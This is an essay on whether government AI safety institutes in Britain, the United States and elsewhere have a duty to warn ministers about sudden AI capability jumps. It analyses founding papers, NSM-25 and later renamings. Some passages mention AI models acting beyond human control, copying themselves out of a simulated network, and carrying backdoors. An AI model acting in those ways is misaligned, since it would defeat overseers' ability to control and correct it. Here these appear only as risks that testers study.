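# Do government AI safety institutes have a duty to warn?

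## What would count as a duty to warn about AI?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and several other governments followed over the next year. The staff, mostly researchers and engineers, give a model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. If a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind agrees, they do this before the public can use the model, an arrangement called pre-release access. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

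Ministers who fund an AI safety institute might assume that its staff will warn them when AI is about to become much more capable. The staff may do so, but that doesn't mean they have a duty to.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI. According to IAPS, the think tank that published the study, the three also have no regulatory powers, so they cannot fine a developer or block a release. The EU AI Office does similar testing, but its main job is regulation, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The other two bodies relevant here are the South Korean and Canadian institutes. All six were original members of the international network of institutes that governments launched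 in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

The British institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Body | Year | Host | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2023 | Cabinet Office | Ministers' decision, no founding statute |
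| CAISSI (United States) | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Executive action, no founding statute |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision of January 2024; powers under the AI Act |
| Japan's institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision, no founding statute |
| South Korea's institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision; the AI framework act, in force since January 2026, now covers it |
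| Canada's institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government programme, no founding statute |

In July 2026 the British government broke up the science and technology department that had housed UK AISI. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

The last column matters because a statute is the first place a lawyer would look for a duty. Four of the six bodies have no statute of their own, so any obligation on their staff would have to come from an executive order, a minister's instruction, an agreement with a developer, or the ordinary rules that bind civil servants.

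### Test results and warnings

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is larger or faster than planners expected. The same rise can therefore be a jump for one government but not for another that expected it.

One example comes from UK AISI, which tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. The institute had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but by February 2026 newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. An official who had planned on eight months would have expected task length to grow almost threefold in a year and eightfold in two. With a five-month doubling time, it grows more than fivefold in a year and nearly twenty-eightfold in two. This counts as a jump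 even if no single model made a startling advance, but only if someone was relying on the old figure.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses what the International Scientific Report on AI calls an "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early have to rely on thin evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, they may be unprepared if AI capabilities suddenly improve.

A published test result does little to help with this, because it has no addressee, concerns a model that the testers have already examined, and may come out after the model does. A warning goes to a particular person while that person can still act, and it includes a claim about what is likely to happen next. The doubling times above are test results, but UK AISI's directors used such evidence in November 2026 to give something closer to a warning. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security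 Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was addressed to one person and looked ahead. In the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors thought that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. They said they were highly uncertain about this, but that does not disqualify it as a warning. Storm forecasters are uncertain too, and if they waited for certainty, their warnings would usually come too late.

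The directors plainly gave a warning. It does not follow that they had to.

### Mandate, power, duty and practice

A mandate is the set of tasks that a law, an order or a policy paper gives to a body. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISSI's tasks as evaluating models for national security risks, making voluntary agreements with developers, and coordinating with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It does not list alerting anyone to a finding. In February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described UK AISI's job as building up scientific evidence to help policymakers keep the country safe. One could argue that helping policymakers must include warning them, but the description does not specify when the institute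 has to speak, or to whom.

A duty to warn is an obligation to tell a named recipient about a danger once a stated condition is met. Lawyers also use the phrase for a therapist's obligation when a patient threatens somebody, and American intelligence agencies use it for their obligation to alert people whom they learn someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. A power to warn is only permission to issue a warning, and a practice is a habit of informing that no text requires. CAISSI may be acquiring such a practice. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

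An invented example shows how much these differ. On a Friday afternoon, testers at an institute finish testing a model that its developer plans to release in ten days. Without human help, the model has broken into the kind of control system that runs water-treatment plants. No earlier model got past the login. The testers tell their director.

If the institute's mandate is only to study, the director must make sure the study is sound. She will want the test repeated, and she will check whether the model found the way in by itself or had come across the answer somewhere. She will then write up the result and probably let the developer comment. Publishing a paper three months later satisfies the mandate, which doesn't require her to act urgently.

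If an institute official has a power rather than a duty to warn, she may call the minister the evening she sees a worrying test result, and the developer cannot complain that she broke a confidence. She may also wait, because the result might not be reproduced in a second run, the institute may have already raised a false alarm, or the developer might show it less next time. She is entitled to weigh these reasons herself. If she waits and is wrong, people can criticise her judgement, but she has done nothing unlawful unless her decision was so unreasonable that a court would strike it down.

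Now suppose a rule required the director to tell the minister within 24 hours of finding that a model can break into essential infrastructure. She could include all her doubts in the message, but she would have to send it even if she thought that unwise. She could still dispute whether one unrepeated test counts as "finding" this, and a director who wanted to stay silent would start with that argument.

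In the case of a practice, her predecessor always texted the minister's private secretary, and this worked well for three years. But this Friday the private secretary has moved to another department, or the minister has indicated that he wants no bad news before next week's summit. She doesn't send the text, and again nobody has broken a rule.

In each of these cases, the minister might know by Friday evening. A conscientious director with only a mandate can still call the minister, and many would. The arrangements lead to different results when somebody has a reason to keep quiet. For example, critics of the informal reporting at CAISSI worry that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, according to ABC News. A warning is therefore weak evidence that an institute had a duty to give it. Evidence of a duty has to come from the text that binds the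 institute.

### Five tests

Five questions will establish whether such a text creates a duty:

1. Who is bound?
2. What triggers the obligation?
3. Whom must they tell?
4. By when?
5. What follows from silence?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the British Parliament, is a good example of a clearly defined duty to report. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says the bill would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those who cut corners. This description specifies who must report, what triggers the duty, the deadline and the penalty, but not who receives the report. The bill would not bind UK AISI, though, and it covers attacks that have already happened.

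The promises that AI developers make in their own safety policies are weaker candidates for a duty to warn. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) collects some of them. Anthropic promised to notify a relevant American government body of models that needed more than a set level of security, and Google DeepMind promised to share information with "appropriate government authorities" once a model reached a critical capability level. These promises specify a trigger and, vaguely, a recipient, but they are voluntary, and companies can change their own policies. They also cover only the company's notice to the government. If an AI safety institute receives that notice, nothing in the company's policy obliges the institute to pass it on to a minister.

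The trigger is the hardest of the five to write. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a government-run effort to build very powerful AI, argues that the threshold for reporting a capability should sit below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The gap between the two levels gives the recipient time to prepare. If a capability doubles every *T* months, becomes dangerous at level *D*, and must be reported at level *R*, the notice is *T* × log₂(*D*/*R*) months. If the reporting level is a quarter of the dangerous one, the recipient gets two doublings, which is sixteen months at eight months per doubling but under ten at UK AISI's newer rate. A threshold that gave comfortable notice when it was written can therefore give too little when progress speeds up, even if the text hasn't changed.

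Thresholds are also hard to set for capabilities that nobody expects. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) places the institutes' tests within a "predict-then-act" pattern, in which governments first estimate threats and then prepare for them. It notes that "if-then" commitments, where a developer agrees in advance on a response to a given capability, partly avoid the need to predict. A duty to warn with an if-then trigger would have the same advantage, and an outsider could check whether a model had done the listed thing. But planners can list only what they have thought of, and a jump in capability is, in part, something they did not expect. The alternative is to tie the trigger to expectations, so that the institute must tell the minister when, say, models can complete tasks twice as long as it last forecast. That would catch surprises in anything the institute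 measures. It would also require the institute to put forecasts on record, and give it a motive to forecast high so that the trigger never goes off.

A smaller problem is when the deadline should start running. Public release is a poor starting point because companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, according to Inc. Russia's summary of UK AISI's letter. Some of those models may never go on sale. Starting the clock when the institute makes its finding avoids this problem, provided the institute has seen the model.

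### Who can enforce it

The consequences of failing to warn depend largely on whom the institute owes the duty to. If it owes the duty to a minister, enforcement is political. The minister can demand an explanation, remove the director or cut the budget, and a parliamentary committee can ask questions in public. All of this depends on the minister having wanted to know, and a minister who preferred not to hear about the water-treatment result is unlikely to punish the director for staying silent.

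A duty owed to the public might get round that, because a court could enforce it. Somebody with enough of a stake could ask a judge to order the institute to issue its warning, or could sue for damages afterwards. But in *X v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995) the House of Lords held that breaking a statutory duty does not by itself entitle the injured person to damages. Parliament must have meant to protect a limited class of people and to let them sue. Many American state courts similarly hold that a duty owed to the public at large is not owed to any particular person. In the invented Friday example, a claimant seeking an order within ten days would also need to know that the institute had found something, and only the institute and the developer know that.

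Legislators can also take a middle course and require the institute to report to them at fixed intervals, as well as to the minister when the trigger is met. Nobody could claim damages for a missed report, but people outside the ministry could see that it was missing, which they couldn't do if the director decided not to make a phone call.

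## What were the British and American institutes founded to do?

The British institute began as part of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, to enable the safe and reliable development of advanced AI. The Taskforce's staff had to test models and research their safety, find new uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. When Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute that November, the institute kept only the testing and research, according to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The other work stayed with policy officials in the science and technology department, so nearly all of the institute's work concerned risk.

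### The British founding paper

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the fullest account of what the British institute was founded to do. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, presented it to Parliament as a command paper. Ministers use command papers to put policy formally before MPs, but the papers are not legislation and MPs don't have to vote on them.

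According to the paper, the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI." The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used "prevent" instead of "minimise". That is a much harder promise to keep, since a single unforeseen advance would break it. Donelan's foreword suggests what kind of surprise ministers had in mind. She called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that caught the American government off guard in 1957, and admitted that progress in AI had come as a surprise.

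The institute was to start with three core functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and helping information pass between developers, governments, academics and the public. Its testers would look at whether a model could help criminals or weapon-makers, how it might affect society, how easily someone could get round its safeguards, and whether people might lose control of it. As part of the last question, they might also track whether AI systems could help build more powerful ones, which the government thought "may lead to rapid advancements in a relatively short amount of time." Ministers were describing a capability jump, without using the term, three years before UK AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the same thing.

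The government said in the paper that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would have no responsibility for decisions about releasing models. It also conceded that tests might not find the limits of what a model can do.

The UK government made two commitments about informing policymakers. The institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, so that they could respond to rapid progress. It would also work with the Central AI Risk Function, a new team in the science and technology department, to feed up-to-date information about frontier AI into government. The government said the second commitment was meant to keep Britain's regulatory framework fit for purpose. That work takes months or years, so the arrangement is poorly suited to emergency alerts.

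### Does minimising surprise mean warning?

There is a good case that it does. If testers discovered a dangerous capability and told nobody, ministers would be as surprised by it later as if nobody had run the test. So the staff can't pursue the aim through research alone, and at some point they have to tell somebody. The institute's lack of regulatory power strengthens the argument. In the invented example of the model that breaks into a water-treatment system, an institute that cannot delay the release can do little with its finding except pass it on to the developer or to somebody with more influence over the developer. In the paper, ministers also expected progress in testing to help governments and companies make better decisions and to "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks."

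The case against a duty to warn starts with the sentence after the mission, which says the institute should minimise surprise by building the tools and knowledge governments need to understand AI's risks and govern it. That sentence doesn't mention alerting people. The line about early warning is a prediction about what better tests might achieve, not an instruction.

The institute could also reduce surprise without ever issuing a warning. For example, it could publish a chart of AI progress every three months. Ministers who read it would come to expect fast progress, so an advance that would otherwise have shocked them would look like a continuation of the trend. That would serve the mission well, provided that ministers read the charts and progress stayed close to the trend.

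Minimising surprise is also a matter of degree. A director who held back an uncertain result for fear of a false alarm could honestly say that she was minimising surprise over the long run.

The wording favors the case against a duty to warn, although what the mission would need in practice favors a duty. An institute that withheld an alarming result would not be breaking a rule, but it would be failing at its own stated purpose, and a parliamentary committee could criticize it for that.

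The five tests give the same answer. The paper names who is to act, since it commits the institute to sharing findings. It names no trigger, because the institute is to share findings whether or not they are alarming. The recipients include practically everyone, and the closest thing to a particular one is the Central AI Risk Function, a team of officials and not a minister. The paper sets no deadline and no consequence for silence, although ministers did make the institute's funding conditional. They promised to keep it at the 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade if the institute showed that it still needed that much.

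A lawyer might also invoke legitimate expectation, a doctrine under which English courts sometimes hold a public body to its promise. The promise normally has to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", a phrase judges have used since a 1990 tax case. A promise to share findings "appropriately" is qualified, and it would be hard to find a claimant who had relied on it.

### The American announcement and strategic vision

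The American institute's first tasks were to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test models for emerging risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and methods of measurement for American industry. The announcement came in the same week as the British one, and the department planned for the two institutes to work together.

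A few days earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gave the Commerce Department several tasks. The institute existed to help carry them out, as the department repeated in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* when it appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the first director. The institute's mandate therefore depended on an order that the next president could revoke.

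Raimondo published a fuller plan for the American institute on 21 May 2024. It rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support other institutions working on the subject. The institute's staff would test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards, noted in *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) that these included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

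Testing for emerging risks is the part of this plan most useful for spotting a jump in AI capabilities, but the plan's summary doesn't say who should receive the results. The department said the institute would tackle problems such as a lack of standard measurements for frontier AI, immature testing methods and poor coordination between governments. These are problems for scientists and standards-writers, and neither the announcement nor the department's account of the vision addressed the risk that a president might learn too late what a model can do.

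### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden came much closer to a duty to warn five months later, on 24 October 2024, when he signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as NSM-25. A national security memorandum is an order from the President to the heads of departments and agencies. It binds them because they work for him, and Congress has no part in it.

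NSM-25 made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Like the British mission, it mentioned surprise, but only once, when Biden listed "avoiding strategic surprise" among the benefits of American leadership in responsible AI. The three clauses directing the institute to pass on what it found are more important.

The pre-release clause required the institute to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests had to cover whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The institute would then "share feedback with the APNSA, interagency counterparts as appropriate, and the respective model developers." The APNSA is the president's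 national security adviser.

Another clause covered cases where the institute or any other agency determined that a general-purpose model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly". The institute would then be the "primary point of contact" through which the government told the developer about the finding and recommended ways to reduce the risk.

The third clause required the institute to report to the President through the national security adviser. The first report was due within 270 days, and at least one more every year after that. In each, the institute had to summarise the findings of its own assessments and of any shared with it. It also had to state whether it had thought any measures necessary to reduce the risks, how well those measures had worked, and whether its testing methods were good enough.

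| Clause of NSM-25 | Bound | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release feedback | The institute | Its tests of an unreleased model identify risks | National security adviser, the developer, other agencies "as appropriate" | Arguably before release | None |
| Dangerous findings | The institute, as the government's channel | The institute or another agency finds that a model could significantly harm public safety | The developer | None | None |
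| Regular report | The institute | The calendar | The President, through the national security adviser | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | None |

The clause on dangerous findings looks the most like a duty to warn, because it is triggered by a danger to the public. But it specifies only who communicates the finding. It assumes that the government will tell the developer but doesn't require it to. The developer may already know what its model can do, and telling the developer doesn't inform a president or minister who is unaware of the danger.

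The regular report does reach the President by a firm date, but urgent findings could go unreported for months. If the institute had filed its first report in July 2025 and discovered something frightening that August, it could have waited until the following July to report it. At the doubling time UK AISI measured for cyber tasks in early 2026, that wait covers more than two doublings. NSM-25 asked for "at minimum one report", so the institute could have reported sooner, but it was not required to. The report also did not have to include a forecast. The institute had to describe the models it had examined, and the President would have had to work out for himself what the next ones might do.

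The Energy Department had a parallel task for nuclear and radiological risks, and its yearly assessment had to include a recommendation on whether corrective action was necessary. The institute only had to say whether it had thought risk mitigation necessary, a slightly weaker requirement. Other agencies had to send the institute the results of their AI tests within 30 days of completing them, while the institute's summary to the President could take a year.

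The pre-release clause was the best of the three as a warning, but its drafting leaves two things unclear. The first is whether the institute had to share its feedback before a model's release. The feedback had to cover the risks found in testing and "any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment." If "prior to deployment" sets the deadline for the feedback, the national security adviser would always hear before the public got the model. If it refers only to when the developer should put the mitigations in place, the adviser could hear afterwards. The second is how long the obligation lasted. It applied to "such testing", meaning the tests of at least two models that the institute had to pursue within 180 days. "At least" could be read to cover every later test, or the obligation could have ended once the institute had tested two models. Either way, the testing was "subject to private sector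 cooperation", so the institute would have had nothing to report if a developer refused to hand over its model.

On a generous reading, then, if the director in the invented water-treatment example had been running the American institute in early 2025, she would have been obliged to tell the national security adviser before the release, ten days away, and to tell the developer as well. Her British counterpart would have had only a mission statement to guide her.

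If she had kept quiet, though, only the President or his staff could have done anything about it. Presidents usually add a line to these documents saying they create no rights enforceable in court, and President Trump did so in the memorandum that replaced this one.

### What became of the three clauses

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The institute lost the order it had been set up to serve, but NSM-25 remained in place. Biden had issued that memorandum to fulfil one section of the order, but it was a separate document. Trump later rescinded it by name, which he would hardly have needed to do if it had already lapsed.

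The deadlines therefore fell after the president who set them had left office. The 180 days for testing two models ended on 22 April 2025, and the 270 days for the first report ended on 21 July. By July the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had announced that he was turning the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

There is no public record that the institute ever sent the report. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, since the White House would tend to keep private a report sent to the President through the national security adviser. The report could have arrived on time and never been made public. It is also quite possible that nobody wrote it, because the new administration had thrown out the policy behind it and was reorganising the office responsible. It is also unclear whether the national security adviser received the feedback that should have come before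 release.

How the clauses ended is much better documented. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Edwards (2026) also reported this in the trade press, in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. NSM-25 had lasted a little over nineteen months, and the second yearly report would have been due within seven weeks.

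NSPM-11 is mostly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly, and it gives the institute no task. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary, who is responsible for the institute. It does contain some reporting duties. For instance, an agency head who wants to keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against the policy must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The Director of National Intelligence must also give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. That is the closest the memorandum comes to assigning someone to watch for dangerous AI, and it gives no one the same task for American models.

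NSPM-11 called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex could include a duty to report on American models, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency run the classified tests that decide which models qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary, and expects the American institute to play a meaningful part because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. In the firm's account of the order, though, nothing requires the institute to report a dangerous finding to the President.

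Testing has continued even though the memorandum that ordered it is no longer in force, because it also depends on agreements with the developers. In May 2026 the institute, then still called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. The American government was probably learning far more about frontier models by then than it had in 2024, but within a month the clauses requiring the institute to report its findings to the White House no longer applied.

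### How easily a minister could change the task

A British minister can easily change the institute's mission, because the founding paper is only a statement of one government's policy. The government's website now labels it a publication of the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government, and later ministers have never had to follow it. Even in 2023, the UK government expected the institute to adjust its activities within its headline mission as the field changed.

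The headline mission has changed as well. Ministers renamed the institute in February 2025 and recast its work around security, which did not require a vote. They told Parliament in a statement of 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The institute's page on the government website, AI Security Institute, now gives the mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI," and no longer includes the word "surprise." In one respect the new version is closer to a duty, because it names governments as recipients, while the old one named only the UK and humanity as beneficiaries. But researchers can deliver a scientific understanding at their own pace, whereas the old mission implied that they should inform ministers before events happened.

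American law has more layers, but it protects the institute's task no better. Congress created NIST by statute, and a Commerce Secretary cannot abolish the agency or rewrite its legal purposes. But the institute is only a unit inside NIST, and everything specific to it has come from the President or the Secretary. Trump removed the institute's original purpose with one signature and its reporting duties with another. Lutnick needed no order to change the rest. He announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that he would reform the institute under Trump's direction, and the following year the institute renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect his directives. Who manages the institute's staff can also be changed in this way. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials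 to the White House, according to a news report summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The same looseness makes a duty quick to create. Biden gave the American institute its reporting duties less than a year after its founding, without asking Congress. A British prime minister could do much the same by writing to UK AISI's directors to specify what would trigger a warning, who would receive it and by when. A successor could withdraw the letter just as quickly, and if it was private, nobody outside government would notice.

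## What did the renamings of 2025 and 2026 take out of view?

The British and American institutes, and the international network they both belong to, all changed their names in 2025 or 2026, the American institute twice. Staff can test the same models under any name. The renamings matter here only if governments also narrowed what staff examine, because staff can't warn about risks they no longer measure.

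The two subjects that matter most for a warning about a capability jump are whether models can work for long periods without people directing them and whether they can help build better models. Either ability might make AI improve much faster than planners expect. The British founding paper covered both, and so did the tests that President Biden ordered in October 2024.

### Britain, February 2025

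Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In its press release, the UK government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on issues including AI-made images of child abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech."

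Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Losing the bias tests matters little for warnings about a capability jump, because they measure how a model treats different people, and their results could stay the same while the model learned to hack into a power station.

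In the press release, Kyle called the new name part of a "logical next step" but also promised that the institute's work wouldn't change. In his written statement to Parliament, "AI Security Institute," he said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on." Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, likewise said that it had concentrated on security from the start. This is mostly fair, since the founding paper covered weapons and cyberattacks. But the paper also included testing how models might affect society, and bias is one of the more obvious effects. Kyle was ruling out part of the original task, even if the staff had never spent much time on it.

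Ministers' statements about loss of control matter more. Every example of a risk in the press release involves a person misusing AI, so someone who read only that could have concluded that the institute was no longer concerned with what models might do by themselves. Kyle corrected this impression in the letter and the written statement. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves." He admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, and told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. Britain therefore kept these risks in the institute's remit before anyone had fully shown that they exist.

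Kyle also widened the remit in one respect, instructing the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (anyone can download and run an open model). A jump could come from a developer that has no agreement with the British government, and testers who waited for an invitation would miss it.

He also told Onwurah that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months, and promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about the institute's work. The promise bound the minister rather than the institute and set no trigger or deadline for reporting. He could pass on only what the staff had told him.

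Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worried less about which subjects the institute would cover than about how well it would examine them. She welcomed signs that it might investigate the dangers of military AI. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear models before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. There were some grounds for her concern, because the government used the press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A separate unit had negotiated the agreement, so it is not evidence that the testers had gone easy on Anthropic. Still, a director whose colleagues are seeking a partnership with a developer has one more reason to hesitate before telling a minister that the developer's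 model is dangerous.

### The United States, June 2025

The American institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name five days before the announcement, and a source who had seen an early draft of the press release said the responsibilities were largely unchanged. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke at an awards ceremony on 27 May of a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?", but said the government would not regulate the answer.

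By 3 June 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security." The department made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, had already given the institute a similar role, so this was less of a concession to companies than it sounds.

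The attention to foreign systems was a much bigger change. CAISI had to assess the capabilities of adversaries' AI, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It also had to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models, and staff can hardly judge influence without examining the models' answers about politics. So Lutnick was giving the American institute a version of the political speech questions that Kyle was taking away from the British one, though only for foreign models.

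Another of CAISI's tasks was to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. This is in tension with warning people, because if CAISI publicly called an American model dangerous, foreign regulators would quote the finding, and the official drafting it would know that.

The main loss was two dangers listed in NSM-25, autonomy and AI that builds AI. The Commerce Department left them out of its own list in June 2025, though it kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

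| Subject | Britain, 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | United States, 2024 | United States, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included, with a new team on crime | Included | Included |
| Effects on society | Included | Bias and free speech removed | Risks to individual rights included | Only "malign foreign influence" |
| Models acting beyond human control | Included | In Kyle's letter and statement, but not the press release | Included | Not named |
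| AI that helps build AI | Included as a possible subject | Not named | Included | Not named |

A Commerce Secretary cannot cancel a presidential memorandum, so for a year CAISI had both the instructions in NSM-25 and the shorter list that Lutnick issued with the renaming. When Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, Lutnick's list was the only public one left.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the 2025 change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He pointed to the center's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and the risks of domestic and foreign models. He was right that testing would continue, and CAISI later completed dozens of evaluations. But the subjects most closely tied to a capability jump had dropped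 off the list.

### Does "demonstrable" rule out a forecast?

CAISI's tests for national security dangers were to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The department didn't define "demonstrable." It could mean a risk that someone has already demonstrated, or one that a test can demonstrate.

If the risk must already have been demonstrated, CAISI should spend little time on dangers that no model has yet posed, which are the ones a warning most needs to cover. The looser meaning also includes risks that could be demonstrated in a test. Testers can put a model in a simulated computer network and watch whether it tries to copy itself elsewhere, so dangerous autonomy would count as demonstrable even if no model had ever escaped.

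Even so, neither meaning quite covers a forecast, such as one based on UK AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks. Testers can show what today's best model does and what last year's did, but they have to infer from the trend what next year's will do. That inference is the useful part for a minister deciding how much to spend on defending hospitals.

The rest of the department's list loosens the limit to demonstrable risks. "Focus on" does not mean "consider only", and "such as" leaves room for other dangers. The department also asked CAISI to assess the capabilities of American and foreign systems and the state of international competition, without the same limit. Assessing competition is hard without some view of who will be ahead next year, so an official who wanted to make forecasts could find authority to do so.

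So the word doesn't forbid a warning, but a reluctant official could use it to justify waiting. The director in the invented water-treatment example could say that one successful break-in had not yet demonstrated anything, and order more tests while the ten days ran out. The word would do more harm if somebody later turned the list into a duty to warn, because only a demonstrated danger would trigger the duty, and by then there might be little time left to prepare.

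### From AI to "super intelligence"

President Trump's reason for the next change had little to do with the institute. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in their letters, reports and policy papers.

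The full text of the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, doesn't mention CAISI. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications as directed, and by 12 October the press was using the name CAISSI.

In late November 2026, NIST's page listed the same six tasks for the institute that Lutnick's department had set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and slightly different wording about which NIST staff it works with. The phrase "demonstrable risks" remained. As far as the documents show, this renaming removed no subject from the institute's work.

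The renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" did make a warning harder to word. The order gives the term the meaning that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An ordinary spam filter would probably qualify. Researchers, though, use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. The arrival of such a system would be the most extreme capability jump, and an American official who wanted to warn that it was close could no longer use its usual name without explaining which meaning she intended. The explanation would take only a sentence, but people need to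 be able to understand a warning quickly.

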